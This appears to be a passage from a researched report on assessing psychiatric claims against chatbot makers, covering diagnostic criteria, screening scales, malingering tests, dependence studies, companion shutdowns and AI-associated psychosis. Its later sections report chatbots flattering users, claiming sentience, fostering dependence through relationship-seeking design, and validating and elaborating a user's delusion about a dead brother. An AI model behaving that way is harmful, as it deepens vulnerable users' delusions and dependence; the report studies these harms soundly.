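| Major depressive episode | Five of nine symptoms for two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest | May fit |
| Manic episode | A week or more of elevated or irritable mood and high energy, with other symptoms | May fit |
| Brief psychotic disorder | Delusions, hallucinations or disorganised speech for at least a day but under a month, then full recovery | May fit |
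| Delusional disorder | One or more delusions for at least a month, without the wider symptoms of schizophrenia | May fit |

PTSD is the diagnosis claimants are most likely to misapply. A user may have nightmares about a chatbot's cruel messages and avoid reminders of them, but cruel messages are not a qualifying event. Rix cites a Dutch survey in which many people had PTSD symptoms after other non-qualifying events, such as divorce or unemployment. ICD-11 is somewhat broader, but Reed explains in *Development and Innovation in the ICD-11 Chapter* that it still requires an event of an "extremely threatening or horrific nature". *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD)*, a chapter on the ICD-11 criteria, recommends considering other diagnoses, including adjustment disorder, when the stressor was less extreme.

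For children, DSM-5-TR counts developmentally inappropriate sexual experiences as sexual violence even without physical force. A clinician could therefore argue that prolonged sexual role-play with a companion chatbot qualifies, but psychiatrists have not settled whether such experiences count when the other party is software. A parent who learns that their child has died by suicide clearly meets the exposure requirement, and could later also meet the criteria for prolonged grief disorder.

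Some people who lost access to GPT-4o in February 2026 may have had every symptom of prolonged grief, including yearning, emotional numbness and a sense of having lost part of themselves, but they could not receive the diagnosis because both DSM-5-TR and ICD-11 require the death of a person. Adjustment disorder fits better because almost any identifiable stressor qualifies. But under DSM-5-TR, the symptoms should end within six months after the stressor and its consequences are over, so a user who is still unable to work long after that probably needs a different diagnosis.

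Unlike depression, which a clinician can diagnose without deciding what caused it, adjustment disorder requires the clinician to accept that the symptoms are a response to the stressor, often mainly on the patient's word. A defendant can therefore dispute the diagnosis and the causal claim together.

Martin, the surveyor who thought he had found limitless energy, had a manic episode with delusions. If his mood and energy had been normal, the diagnosis would have depended largely on how long the delusions lasted. DSM-5-TR separates brief psychotic disorder from delusional disorder at one month, while ICD-11 generally requires three months of delusions for delusional disorder. A doctor who sees a patient in the second week cannot know how long the delusions will last and can mark the diagnosis "provisional", so a later change of diagnosis need not mean that the first doctor made a mistake.

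No diagnosis specifies a chatbot as the cause. DSM-5-TR's "substance/medication-induced" disorders cover only the physical effects of a substance on the nervous system. Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Parallel Consultation* that "AI-associated psychosis" is a description and not an established diagnosis. Emotional dependence on a chatbot has no diagnosis of its own either, and ICD-11's gaming disorder covers only video games.

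### Questionnaires and interviews

Clinicians and researchers often start with the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. The person rates how often nine problems have bothered them over the past two weeks, each from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. Scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven questions, a maximum score of 21, and cut-offs of 5, 10 and 15. On both questionnaires, 10 is the usual threshold for suggesting a fuller assessment.

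A PHQ-9 score of 10 or more works well for deciding whom to interview about depression, but it is not a diagnosis. Levis, Benedetti and Thombs combined many studies in 2019 and found that this cut-off identified about 88% of people with major depression and correctly ruled it out in about 85% of those without it. If 100 people in a group of 1,000 have depression, the questionnaire would flag 88 of them and 135 of the other 900, so only 39% of those flagged would have the disorder. Counting everyone who reaches the cut-off therefore greatly overstates how many people are ill.

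Kahlon and colleagues cite an online survey of 20,847 American adults in which more frequent AI use was associated with a 30% greater risk of moderate depression. That finding is based on symptoms people reported, not on clinicians' diagnoses. A questionnaire and an interview may identify different people even when their totals match. In *The German version of the Posttraumatic Stress Disorder Checklist for DSM-5 (PCL-5)*, 63% of participants reached the checklist's cut-off and 61.6% met the criteria in an interview, but those percentages alone don't show that they were the same people.

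For delusions, researchers often use the 21-question version of the Peters Delusions Inventory. For each unusual belief that people report, they rate how distressing it is, how much they think about it and how convinced they are. The inventory has no accepted cut-off for diagnosis. When Peters and colleagues tested this version in 2004, about 11% of healthy adults scored above the average for patients with delusions, and the three ratings distinguished patients from healthy adults better. A heavy chatbot user could sensibly answer yes to the question about whether computers can influence the way they think.

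The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale is a structured interview about suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The interviewer distinguishes a wish to be dead from active suicidal thoughts, and asks about intent, planning and past behaviour. The answers give a clear record of what the person reported and when, and some call for urgent help. The scale does not diagnose a disorder or show what caused the thoughts. It also predicts suicide poorly, and England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence tells clinicians not to use such scales for that purpose.

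The most thorough of these instruments is a structured diagnostic interview such as the SCID-5, in which a trained clinician works through the DSM criteria with set questions and follow-ups. The clinician can then establish whether the person's account meets the criteria for a current or past disorder, but not whether the account is true.

### How often clinicians agree

A diagnosis is stronger evidence if a second clinician would reach it independently. Researchers measure this agreement with kappa, the proportion of the possible agreement beyond chance that two clinicians reach. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree.

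For *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), researchers at 11 academic centres had two clinicians separately interview the same patient on different occasions. The clinicians used their ordinary methods and did not know of any earlier diagnosis. The results for adults included these:

| Diagnosis | Pooled kappa | Individual sites | Researchers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
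| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 and 0.73 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 and 0.50 | Good |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 | Questionable |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | One site only | Questionable |

If each clinician diagnoses depression in 30% of a clinic's patients, a kappa of 0.28 means that the second clinician will confirm the first's diagnosis about 50% of the time (0.30 + 0.28 × 0.70). For an equally common disorder with a kappa of 0.67, the figure is about 77%. The adult results give no kappa for adjustment disorder, brief psychotic disorder or delusional disorder, three of the diagnoses most relevant to chatbots.

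The ratings are also generous by older standards. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading researchers in the 1970s called a kappa satisfactory only above 0.7. In the paper's own study, 1,038 doctors in 19 countries diagnosed written cases. Two doctors reading the same case agreed about 55% of the time, and more experienced doctors did no better. The share of all doctors who gave the expected answer was 88% for the depression case, 94% for the bipolar case, and 37% to 54% for three schizophrenia cases.

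The depression result suggests that much of the disagreement in the field trials arose because the two clinicians heard different things. Patients' symptoms and answers change between interviews. Reed reports kappas of 0.45 to 0.88 for ICD-11, but in those studies both clinicians relied on the same information. In a lawsuit, each side's expert usually interviews the claimant separately, sometimes months apart, so the lower American figures are probably a better estimate of how well experts agree when they rely only on an ordinary interview.

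Structured interviews improve diagnostic agreement. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reported a kappa of 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalized anxiety in a sample of 60 people. A meta-analysis cited in *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* found 0.61 to 0.81 for versions of the SCID. But two experts can agree and still be wrong, especially if the claimant has given them the same inaccurate account.

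### Checking for exaggeration

A therapist generally trusts a patient's account, because the aim is to help. A forensic assessor, who examines someone for a court, has to consider whether the person is exaggerating or inventing symptoms. Doing so deliberately for an external reward, such as damages, is called malingering, which DSM-5-TR does not classify as a mental disorder.

Assessors use two kinds of test to check whether reported problems are credible. Symptom validity tests include questions about complaints that genuine patients rarely report, or rarely report together. The MMPI-3, a personality questionnaire with 335 true-or-false items, has several scales for this, and the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS) is designed only for this purpose. Performance validity tests are for people who report impaired memory or concentration. They look difficult but are easy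 enough for most people with real impairments to pass. In one common design, the person sees 50 pictures and then picks each one out of a pair. Someone who only guessed would get about 25 right and would have less than a 2% chance of getting 17 or fewer, so a score that low suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them.

Few cases are that clear, and psychologists disagree about the rest. A 2014 review by Van Impelen and colleagues found that the SIMS wrongly flagged too many people with some genuine conditions, including schizophrenia. This is a serious problem in chatbot cases, because someone who really came to believe that a chatbot was sending secret messages will report very unusual experiences. Failing a test also doesn't show why someone exaggerated, and a person with real symptoms may overstate them for fear that nobody will take them seriously.

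Experts also dispute how common malingering is. In a 2002 survey by Mittenberg and colleagues, American neuropsychologists estimated that about 30% of their personal injury cases involved probable exaggeration. Young, reviewing the research in 2015, suggested about 15%, with a wide margin either way. The rate affects how likely it is that a person who fails a test is exaggerating. If a hypothetical test catches 80% of exaggerators and wrongly flags 10% of honest people, 77% of those who fail are exaggerating when 30% of claimants exaggerate, but only 47% are when 10% of claimants do.

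Because of these limits, assessors rely heavily on records made before the dispute, when no one had a lawsuit in mind, such as doctors' notes, prescriptions, school reports and work attendance. These records also correct for the "good old days" bias, the tendency of injured people to remember their earlier health as better than it was.

But old records have gaps, and defendants can read too much into those gaps. Someone who never mentioned depression to a doctor may still have had it, and the absence of chatbots from a doctor's notes proves very little. Kahlon and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of Americans aged 12 to 21 in which 63.3% of those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. Claimants also object that a search through years of therapy notes exposes private matters unrelated to the claim.

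### A score that rises from 8 to 14

Leanne, a hypothetical 34-year-old bookkeeper, sees her doctor about headaches in early March and scores 8 on the PHQ-9. That week she starts using a companion chatbot, and soon she uses it for three hours a night. In early May she feels awful, goes back to the doctor and scores 14. She blames the chatbot.

She reported more symptoms in the second fortnight than in the first, and her score moved from the mild range to the moderate one. The six-point rise is probably more than measurement error, since six points is the smallest change that England's NHS talking-therapy services count as reliable. It is reasonable to take her seriously and assess her properly.

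The total does not show which symptoms got worse. Leanne's six-point increase could consist of three points for sleep, two for tiredness and one for concentration, in which case she may simply be staying up too late. The chatbot might well be responsible for her lost sleep, but a depressive episode requires low mood or loss of interest.

Regression to the mean could explain part of the rise. Scores fluctuate, so the scores before and after an unusually high one tend to be closer to average. Suppose that people like Leanne average 4 points, with the same spread in both months, and that scores two months apart have a correlation of 0.6. The expected March score for people who score 14 in May is then 4 + 0.6 × (14 − 4) = 10. Their scores would rise by an average of four points even if none of them had ever used a chatbot. Leanne's March score of 8 is only two points below the expected 10.

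This explanation depends on how Leanne's case was found. She went back to her doctor because she felt awful, so her case was selected because she was having a bad month. If she deletes the app in May and scores 10 in July, the improvement is weak evidence that the chatbot was harming her, since the regression calculation predicts 10 anyway. If researchers had instead recruited her in March because she scored 8, the same calculation would predict a fall to 6.4 in May, and her rise to 14 would be harder to dismiss.

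A full assessment would begin with a structured interview to find out whether Leanne meets the criteria for depression or adjustment disorder. The clinician would ask about earlier episodes, alcohol, medication and events such as a break-up, and would arrange blood tests if a physical illness could explain her tiredness. Her employer's records might show whether she had begun missing deadlines. If she is suing, the assessor would add validity tests and ask for older medical notes, which might contain other PHQ-9 scores. Three scores of 2 or 3 from earlier years would suggest that her 14 reflects a real change, while a 13 from two winters ago would suggest a recurring problem.

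The assessor would also compare the dates in Leanne's conversation log with what other people remember. If her sister says that Leanne stopped answering calls and lost interest in her choir in January, the depression probably began before she installed the app.

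## Dependence on companion chatbots

Leanne, the bookkeeper whose depression score rose from 8 to 14, used her companion chatbot for three hours a night. That makes her a heavy user, but it doesn't show that she was dependent on it. Researchers, journalists and lawyers use the word "dependence" for several different things, some of them harmless.

### Attachment, heavy use, problematic use and dependence

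Attachment is an emotional bond with a chatbot, strong enough that the user would miss it. Heavy use refers only to how much someone uses a chatbot. A translator who works with a chatbot for seven hours a day may feel nothing for it, while someone who talks to a companion chatbot for ten minutes before bed may be deeply attached.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) defines problematic use as use that someone struggles to control and that disrupts the rest of their life. It need not involve affection for the chatbot or a relationship with it. For example, a student might miss deadlines because she cannot stop asking a chatbot to recheck her essays.

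A user is emotionally dependent on a chatbot if they cannot control their reliance on it and the reliance continues despite harm. People also rely on spouses, dogs and diaries, so reliance alone is not a sign of trouble. A user who can still stop, or who is not being harmed, is attached but not dependent.

People can become attached to a chatbot without becoming dependent on it. In a five-week experiment in 2024, Chandra and colleagues had 89 adults talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day about subjects such as personal struggles and stress. By the end, these participants reported more attachment, but their dependence had not measurably increased.

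Estimates of attachment therefore don't measure dependence. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be about 1.8 million of 1.2 billion users, but nobody knows how many of those 1.8 million have lost control of their use or come to harm.

### Gaming disorder as a template

Neither ICD-11 nor DSM-5-TR lists dependence on a chatbot. The closest comparison is gaming disorder, which ICD-11 includes alongside gambling disorder. But DSM-5-TR lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study.

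The table replaces "gaming" with "chatbot use" in the ICD-11 requirements for gaming disorder. Hanna, who has not worked for seven months and talks to almost nobody but her chatbot, is a good test case for the adapted requirements.

| ICD-11 requirement | Does Hanna meet it? |
|---|---|
| Impaired control over when, how often and how long she uses it | Unknown. Failed attempts to cut down would be good evidence. |
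| Growing priority over other interests and daily activities | Probably, unless she gave up work and friends first and turned to the chatbot afterwards |
| Use continues or escalates despite negative consequences | Only if her use has contributed to those consequences |
| Marked distress or significant impairment | Yes |
| A duration of normally 12 months | Not yet, but a clinician can diagnose earlier if the case is severe |

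The template is useful because it focuses on Hanna's control over her chatbot use rather than the hours she spends on it. But it does not establish whether her chatbot use or her isolation came first. If social anxiety had already confined Hanna to her flat, the chatbot may be how she copes, and taking it away could leave her worse off. The psychologist Daniel Kardefelt-Winther has long argued that researchers mistake this kind of coping for addiction.

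A clinician who thinks Hanna meets the requirements could use ICD-11's residual category, "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours". Her lawyers would then have a diagnostic code, but the defendant's expert would point out that there are no agreed criteria for applying it to chatbots.

Other critics object to the whole approach. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux argued in 2025 that "ChatGPT addiction" is a doubtful concept, and that intensive use is not an illness without clear evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and loss of function. They object partly because researchers often apply the criteria for drug addiction to a popular activity and then find that many people are addicted to it. In a satirical study published in 2020, Satchell and colleagues reworded questionnaires on social media addiction to ask about spending time with friends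 in person. By the usual scoring rules, 69% of participants met the threshold for addiction.

The objection is strong against criteria such as thinking about the activity a lot or using it to cheer oneself up, which describe most hobbies. It is weaker against the ICD-11 requirements, because few people who just enjoy an activity lose both control of it and their job. Gaming disorder also does not require tolerance (needing more and more) or withdrawal symptoms, so a clinician does not have to decide whether missing a companion chatbot resembles drug withdrawal.

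### Scales and their validation

Researchers usually measure these patterns with questionnaires. Yu and colleagues published the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale in 2024. Its 11 statements cover preoccupation with ChatGPT, difficulty controlling use, interference with tasks and sleep, hiding use from others, and turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety. People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 4.

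In the validation study, people with higher scores also reported more depression and psychological distress, which suggests that the scale measures more than frequency of use. But part of that association may come from the scale's own questions, since people who feel helpless or anxious are more likely to agree that they use ChatGPT to relieve those feelings. Researchers have calculated how many true cases the PHQ-9 catches and how many healthy people it wrongly flags, but they can't do the same for this scale because no official diagnosis exists.

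Researchers also alter the scale. Suh and colleagues left out two statements, one about feeling anxious and irritable without access and one about failing to cut down, because another questionnaire in their survey covered similar ground. They added a statement about becoming absorbed and used five response options. Their scores therefore exclude two of the signs that most resemble addiction and are not comparable with those of Yu and colleagues.

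In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured emotional dependence with the nine-question Affective Dependence Scale, which Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues had developed for dependence on other people. Its questions cover distress at separation and a feeling of needing the other party. They are easy to apply to chatbots, but a high score may not mean the same thing, because a partner can be away for a weekend while a companion chatbot is always available on the user's phone.

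### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran the best-known trial on dependence. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. They asked participants to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each pairing one version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one task (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice).

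The differences between the groups were small. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that the engaging-voice group scored 0.11 points lower than the text group on the five-point dependence scale, and the neutral-voice group scored 0.07 points lower. People who discussed personal topics scored 0.06 points lower on dependence than those who chose their own topics, but 0.03 points higher on a four-point loneliness scale.

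Even these results are not pure effects of random assignment, because they are adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. The engaging-voice group used it for an average of 6.16 minutes a day and the text group for 4.35. If an engaging voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, holding time constant removes part of the effect the analysis is meant to measure.

The most quoted finding is that heavier users ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, with more problematic use. But participants chose how many extra minutes to spend with ChatGPT, and someone who had just lost a job or a partner might both talk to it more and become lonelier. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's scores at the start, but that cannot account for events during the month.

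A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), gives some evidence that people who are already lonelier use chatbots more. Participants who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more during the study (correlation −0.09). Longer use was also associated with a fall in socialising over the study (−0.22). Even if that whole association is causal, time spent using ChatGPT explains about 5% of the variation in how much participants' socialising changed.

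The trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the slight average falls in loneliness and socialising. Dependence was first measured after a week of use, so any that developed in the first few days counted as part of the starting point. Of the people recruited, 61% did not complete the study, and those who remained may have been unusually comfortable with the chatbot or motivated by the $100 payment.

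For lawsuits, the study's most important limitation is how little participants used the chatbot. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Neither side's lawyer could safely apply the results to Leanne, who used a chatbot for three hours a night.

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT use by surveying more than 4,000 users and running automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as affection or requests for emotional support. Among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never showed a given sign, but a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users could therefore hide a serious effect on a few. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or a change in their lives had led these few to use it this way.

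### Chatbots designed to seek a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the chatbot's manner more directly. They made five versions of one open model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adjusting its internal activity along a single dimension. The versions ranged from cold and formal to one that joked, professed feelings and claimed experiences of its own. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

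On scales from 0 to 100, people with the relationship-seeking versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended than people with the relationship-avoiding ones, and about 6 points more interest in seeking AI companionship in future. The appeal of the relationship-seeking versions faded, however. Participants initially found them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. These results are better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations with how much time people chose to spend with chatbots, because participants were randomly assigned to a version.

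The strongest effects came from moderately relationship-seeking versions, not the most extreme one. By the study's measure, a typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level.

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from addiction research between wanting something and liking it. A smoker, for example, may crave cigarettes more while enjoying them less. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of "dependency formation" because their sadness at separation rose while their enjoyment fell. However, about a quarter of people would fit this pattern even if both trends were random noise.

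The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person fitted the pattern. When the researchers combined relationship-seeking with emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. But a person can fit the pattern without losing control or being harmed. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants knew their daily access was about to end.

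The trial found no average harm or benefit to mental health from the relationship-seeking versions. Their average effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05, so a large average effect over four weeks is very unlikely. People assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with 1,506 people who had only one conversation suggests that the politics group may have improved while the emotional group stayed the same, but the researchers did not randomise people between those two studies.

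Sycophancy may also bring users back. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, with 1,604 participants, on AI advice about interpersonal conflicts. Participants who received sycophantic advice were less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again.

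Despite the paper's title, wanting to return to a chatbot is not dependence in the sense that matters for an injury claim, since people also return to services that help them. The result on conflict is more worrying because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. A chatbot could therefore damage a user's friendships even if the user can still control how much they use it.

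### One year later

Most trials end after about a month, which may be too short for dependence to develop. A year after the 2024 experiment, Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 of its 149 participants. People who had been more motivated to use AI in 2024, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, reported more problematic use in 2025. Each additional standard deviation in overall motivation was associated with problematic use scores 0.37 points higher on the five-point scale.

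Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for about 60% of this association in the statistical model, compared with 18% for frequency of use. If that holds up, companies that monitor only for long hours are looking for the wrong sign. But the survey measured emotional use and problematic use at the same time, and the two questionnaires overlap. Someone who reports using AI "to manage my feelings" on one will probably also agree on the other that they turn to it when anxious.

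Suh and colleagues did not measure problematic use in 2024, so some participants may already have had the problem that their motivation appeared to predict. Few participants had a serious problem, with only seven scoring above the midpoint of the scale. The people who dropped out were more likely to have reported a mental health condition, so the study probably lost some of those most at risk.

In the follow-up, participants whom the researchers had assigned to five weeks of social and emotional conversations did not differ detectably in problematic use a year later from those who had kept to their normal habits. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect, but the result is evidence against the idea that a few weeks of such conversations commonly start a lasting problem.

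### Loneliness

AI companions can make people feel less lonely, at least for a while. In experiments published in 2026, De Freitas and colleagues found that a session with one reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit. They also found reductions in loneliness over a week of daily use.

These results are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues, who found that relationship-seeking chatbots improved mood straight after a conversation but did not improve social health over a month. Relief after a conversation may not last. Their study also used a general-purpose model and participants from the general population, many of whom were probably not lonely and so had little to gain.

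*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of 404 regular users, found no direct link between session length and loneliness. Heavier users did have smaller social networks, but the survey cannot show whether they had withdrawn from people or had few friends to begin with. Problematic use was highest in two groups, which the researchers called "Lonely Moderate Users" and "Fulfilled Dependent Users". As the second label indicates, a person can score high on problematic use and still be fairly content.

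### When a companion disappears

Some users blame their distress on losing a chatbot. In February 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. Users could still talk to their companions, but many felt that the characters had become different people, and some mourned them. The company restored the feature for existing users the next month. Users reacted similarly when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. After the companion app Soulmate closed, Banks surveyed 58 of its users, who often described the loss as a death. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service.

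Such accounts come from people who chose to speak up. To look for a wider pattern, *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 shutdowns, restrictions and other changes on 19 platforms. For 19 of those changes, it analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments in total, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. It used automated classifiers to find expressions of distress, and three unrelated forums to allow for general trends.

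On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% when the change took effect. The odds rose by 6% for stress and by 11% for suicidal expression, although the 95% interval for the last estimate included the possibility of no change. These increases are relative, so if the classifier had been flagging 10 posts in every 1,000 as suicidal expression, it would now flag about 11.

Several kinds of distress rose more when a change removed something users needed to continue the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic conversation. Loneliness and depression also rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations. Stress tended to fade over the following days.

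Do and colleagues studied what communities wrote and did not measure whether anyone became ill. Upset users may post more after a change and contented users less, which would raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody's mental health had changed. A classifier trained on posts about bereavement or suicide may also misclassify posts saying that a companion "died". Except when users lost access completely, the researchers included a change only if there was evidence that users had reacted badly, so the average probably overstates the effect of a typical change.

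Half of the 30 changes had a safety or regulatory reason. Character.AI, for example, barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025 after the suicide of a 14-year-old user, and some young people found the loss very distressing. Such a company may face claims both from users it allowed to become attached and from users it then cut off. Distress at a necessary change is a good reason to give notice, though it does not show that the company should have left the product unchanged. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an AI interaction reduced their sense of loss, especially among more attached users.

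### Two hard cases

Joan, a hypothetical 72-year-old widow, talks to a companion chatbot for an hour every evening. She sleeps better and feels less lonely than she did a year ago. She has also stopped going to her weekly lunch club and sees her neighbours less.

On these facts, Joan is attached to the chatbot but not dependent on it, and she has no disorder. She relies on it, but nothing suggests that she cannot control her use, and she is not distressed or impaired. It is harder to decide whether seeing fewer people is a harm in itself. If she went to the lunch club only because her evenings were unbearable, she may have lost little. But a chatbot cannot notice if she falls, and she may not have neighbours to turn to when she needs them.

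Joan would be dependent if she wanted to go back to the club but kept cancelling to stay with the chatbot, and her friends stopped inviting her. Even then, she would not necessarily have a disorder, so in England she would probably have no claim for psychiatric injury.

Tomasz, a hypothetical 38-year-old electrician, talked to the same companion chatbot most nights for two years until the company shut it down. He cried for several days, slept badly for two weeks and wrote a long farewell to the character. He never missed work, and he still saw his friends at weekends.

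His grief is good evidence of attachment, but it does not show dependence, any more than mourning a dog would. The relevant evidence of dependence is how he lived in the two years before the shutdown, when he kept up his job and his friendships and, as far as anyone knows, could stop when he wanted to. Two bad weeks are not a disorder either, but if he were still unable to work two months later, a psychiatrist might well diagnose an adjustment disorder. He would then have a recognised illness without ever having been dependent.

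In a dispute, Tomasz's old conversations would be the best record of how he used the companion, including any nights when he tried to log off and couldn't. He should export them before the company wipes its servers.

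## Delusions and psychosis during chatbot use

Tomasz, the electrician who mourned his companion chatbot, always knew it was software. Other users have lost touch with reality, and some blame the chatbot. Doctors have described patients who became delusional while using one, and in some cases the chatbot can be seen encouraging the delusion in the conversation log. There is much weaker evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

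### Delusion, psychosis and mania

DSM-5-TR defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence" (quoted in Moore, Anthis and colleagues, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, 2026). A belief about something possible, such as a husband's infidelity, can therefore be a delusion if no evidence could change the person's mind. Clinicians also consider whether other people in the person's culture or religion share the belief.

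Psychosis is a broader term for a serious loss of contact with reality, mainly through delusions or hallucinations. A hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, such as a voice. Engineers also use the word for a chatbot's false statements, and *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* warns against confusing the two meanings. In chatbot cases, delusions are much more common than hallucinations or disordered thinking, according to Olisaeloka and colleagues.

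Mania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy. Some people develop delusions during a manic episode, often about their own importance, but mania and psychosis can each occur without the other.

AI-associated psychosis means psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during chatbot use. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist who has treated several such patients, prefers this term to "AI psychosis", according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. The term describes when the symptoms occurred and leaves their cause open.

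A person can hold a strange belief about a chatbot without being delusional. Nadia, a hypothetical 29-year-old teacher, thinks her chatbot may be conscious. She enjoys arguing about it with friends, admits she could be wrong and goes to work as usual, so she isn't delusional. She might be delusional if she became certain that the chatbot had chosen her for a mission and that anyone who disagreed was part of a plot. Some cases are less clear. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who report "spiritual awakenings" that psychiatry does not recognise as mental illness but that can still be destabilising.

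A delusion about AI is not necessarily a case of AI-associated psychosis either. Victor, also hypothetical, is sure that an AI controls his thoughts through his phone. He has never used a chatbot, and a century ago he might have had a similar delusion about a different machine.

### Catalyst, amplifier, coauthor or object

Flathers, Roux and Torous have proposed that "AI psychosis" covers several different phenomena, depending on the role AI plays in a patient's delusions. Torous says that what he and his colleagues see in emergency departments and clinics seems very different from the press accounts (Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026)). Their typology has four roles:

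- A catalyst brings on new symptoms in someone who was previously healthy.
- An amplifier worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas.
- A coauthor develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges.
- An object is what the delusion is about, as when a user believes that the chatbot is a god.

One chatbot can play several of these roles. Martin, the surveyor who thought he had discovered limitless energy, developed his theory with a chatbot, so the chatbot was a coauthor. It was also a catalyst if he was well until February, but an amplifier if he was already becoming manic in December. It would also be an object if he came to believe that the chatbot was a captive genius.

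The most important distinction in a lawsuit is whether the chatbot triggered the psychosis (a catalyst) or worsened symptoms the person already had (an amplifier). It is also the hardest to establish, because it depends on the person's health before the conversations began.

### The proposed feedback loop

Several researchers think that users and chatbots can reinforce each other's false statements. They compare this to folie à deux, a rare condition in which one person takes on another's delusion. The proposed loop has roughly these steps:

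1. The user, who has come to trust the chatbot through ordinary use, raises an unusual idea.
2. The chatbot validates it.
3. The chatbot elaborates on the idea with new details or plans, and the user becomes more convinced.
4. The user withdraws from people who might disagree and spends more time with the chatbot.
5. The user loses sleep, which makes it harder to judge what is real, and returns to the chatbot with a stranger idea.

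*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that follows part of this sequence. The patient was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but no history of psychosis or mania. After what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o. She asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

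A chatbot warned a woman that it could never replace her brother. But as she kept pressing it through another sleepless night, it listed online traces of him, said that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and told her she was not crazy. Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him.

Her log documents the validation and elaboration. But she had lost sleep before she opened the chatbot, so sleep loss may have started the process rather than resulted from it. She was also taking a prescribed stimulant for ADHD, which can contribute to psychosis.

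Researchers have the most direct evidence for validation and elaboration, because chat logs record them. They know about isolation and lost sleep mainly from what patients and families report afterwards. To test the whole loop, researchers would have to measure a user's conviction, sleep and social contact repeatedly as the loop developed, which existing studies did not do.

### Evidence from conversation logs

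Moore and colleagues analysed chat logs from 19 people who considered their own chatbot use harmful or whose families did. The researchers recruited participants through a survey, a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists. They left out logs without signs of delusions, so the study cannot show how common delusions are among chatbot users.

The logs contain 391,562 messages. A language model labelled each one for 28 features, such as whether the chatbot claimed to be sentient, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Agreement between the model and the majority of human raters was moderate (kappa 0.57).

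The chatbots implied or claimed that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. More than 70% of their messages counted as sycophantic, but this category includes summarising what the user has said to show understanding, which a good therapist also does.

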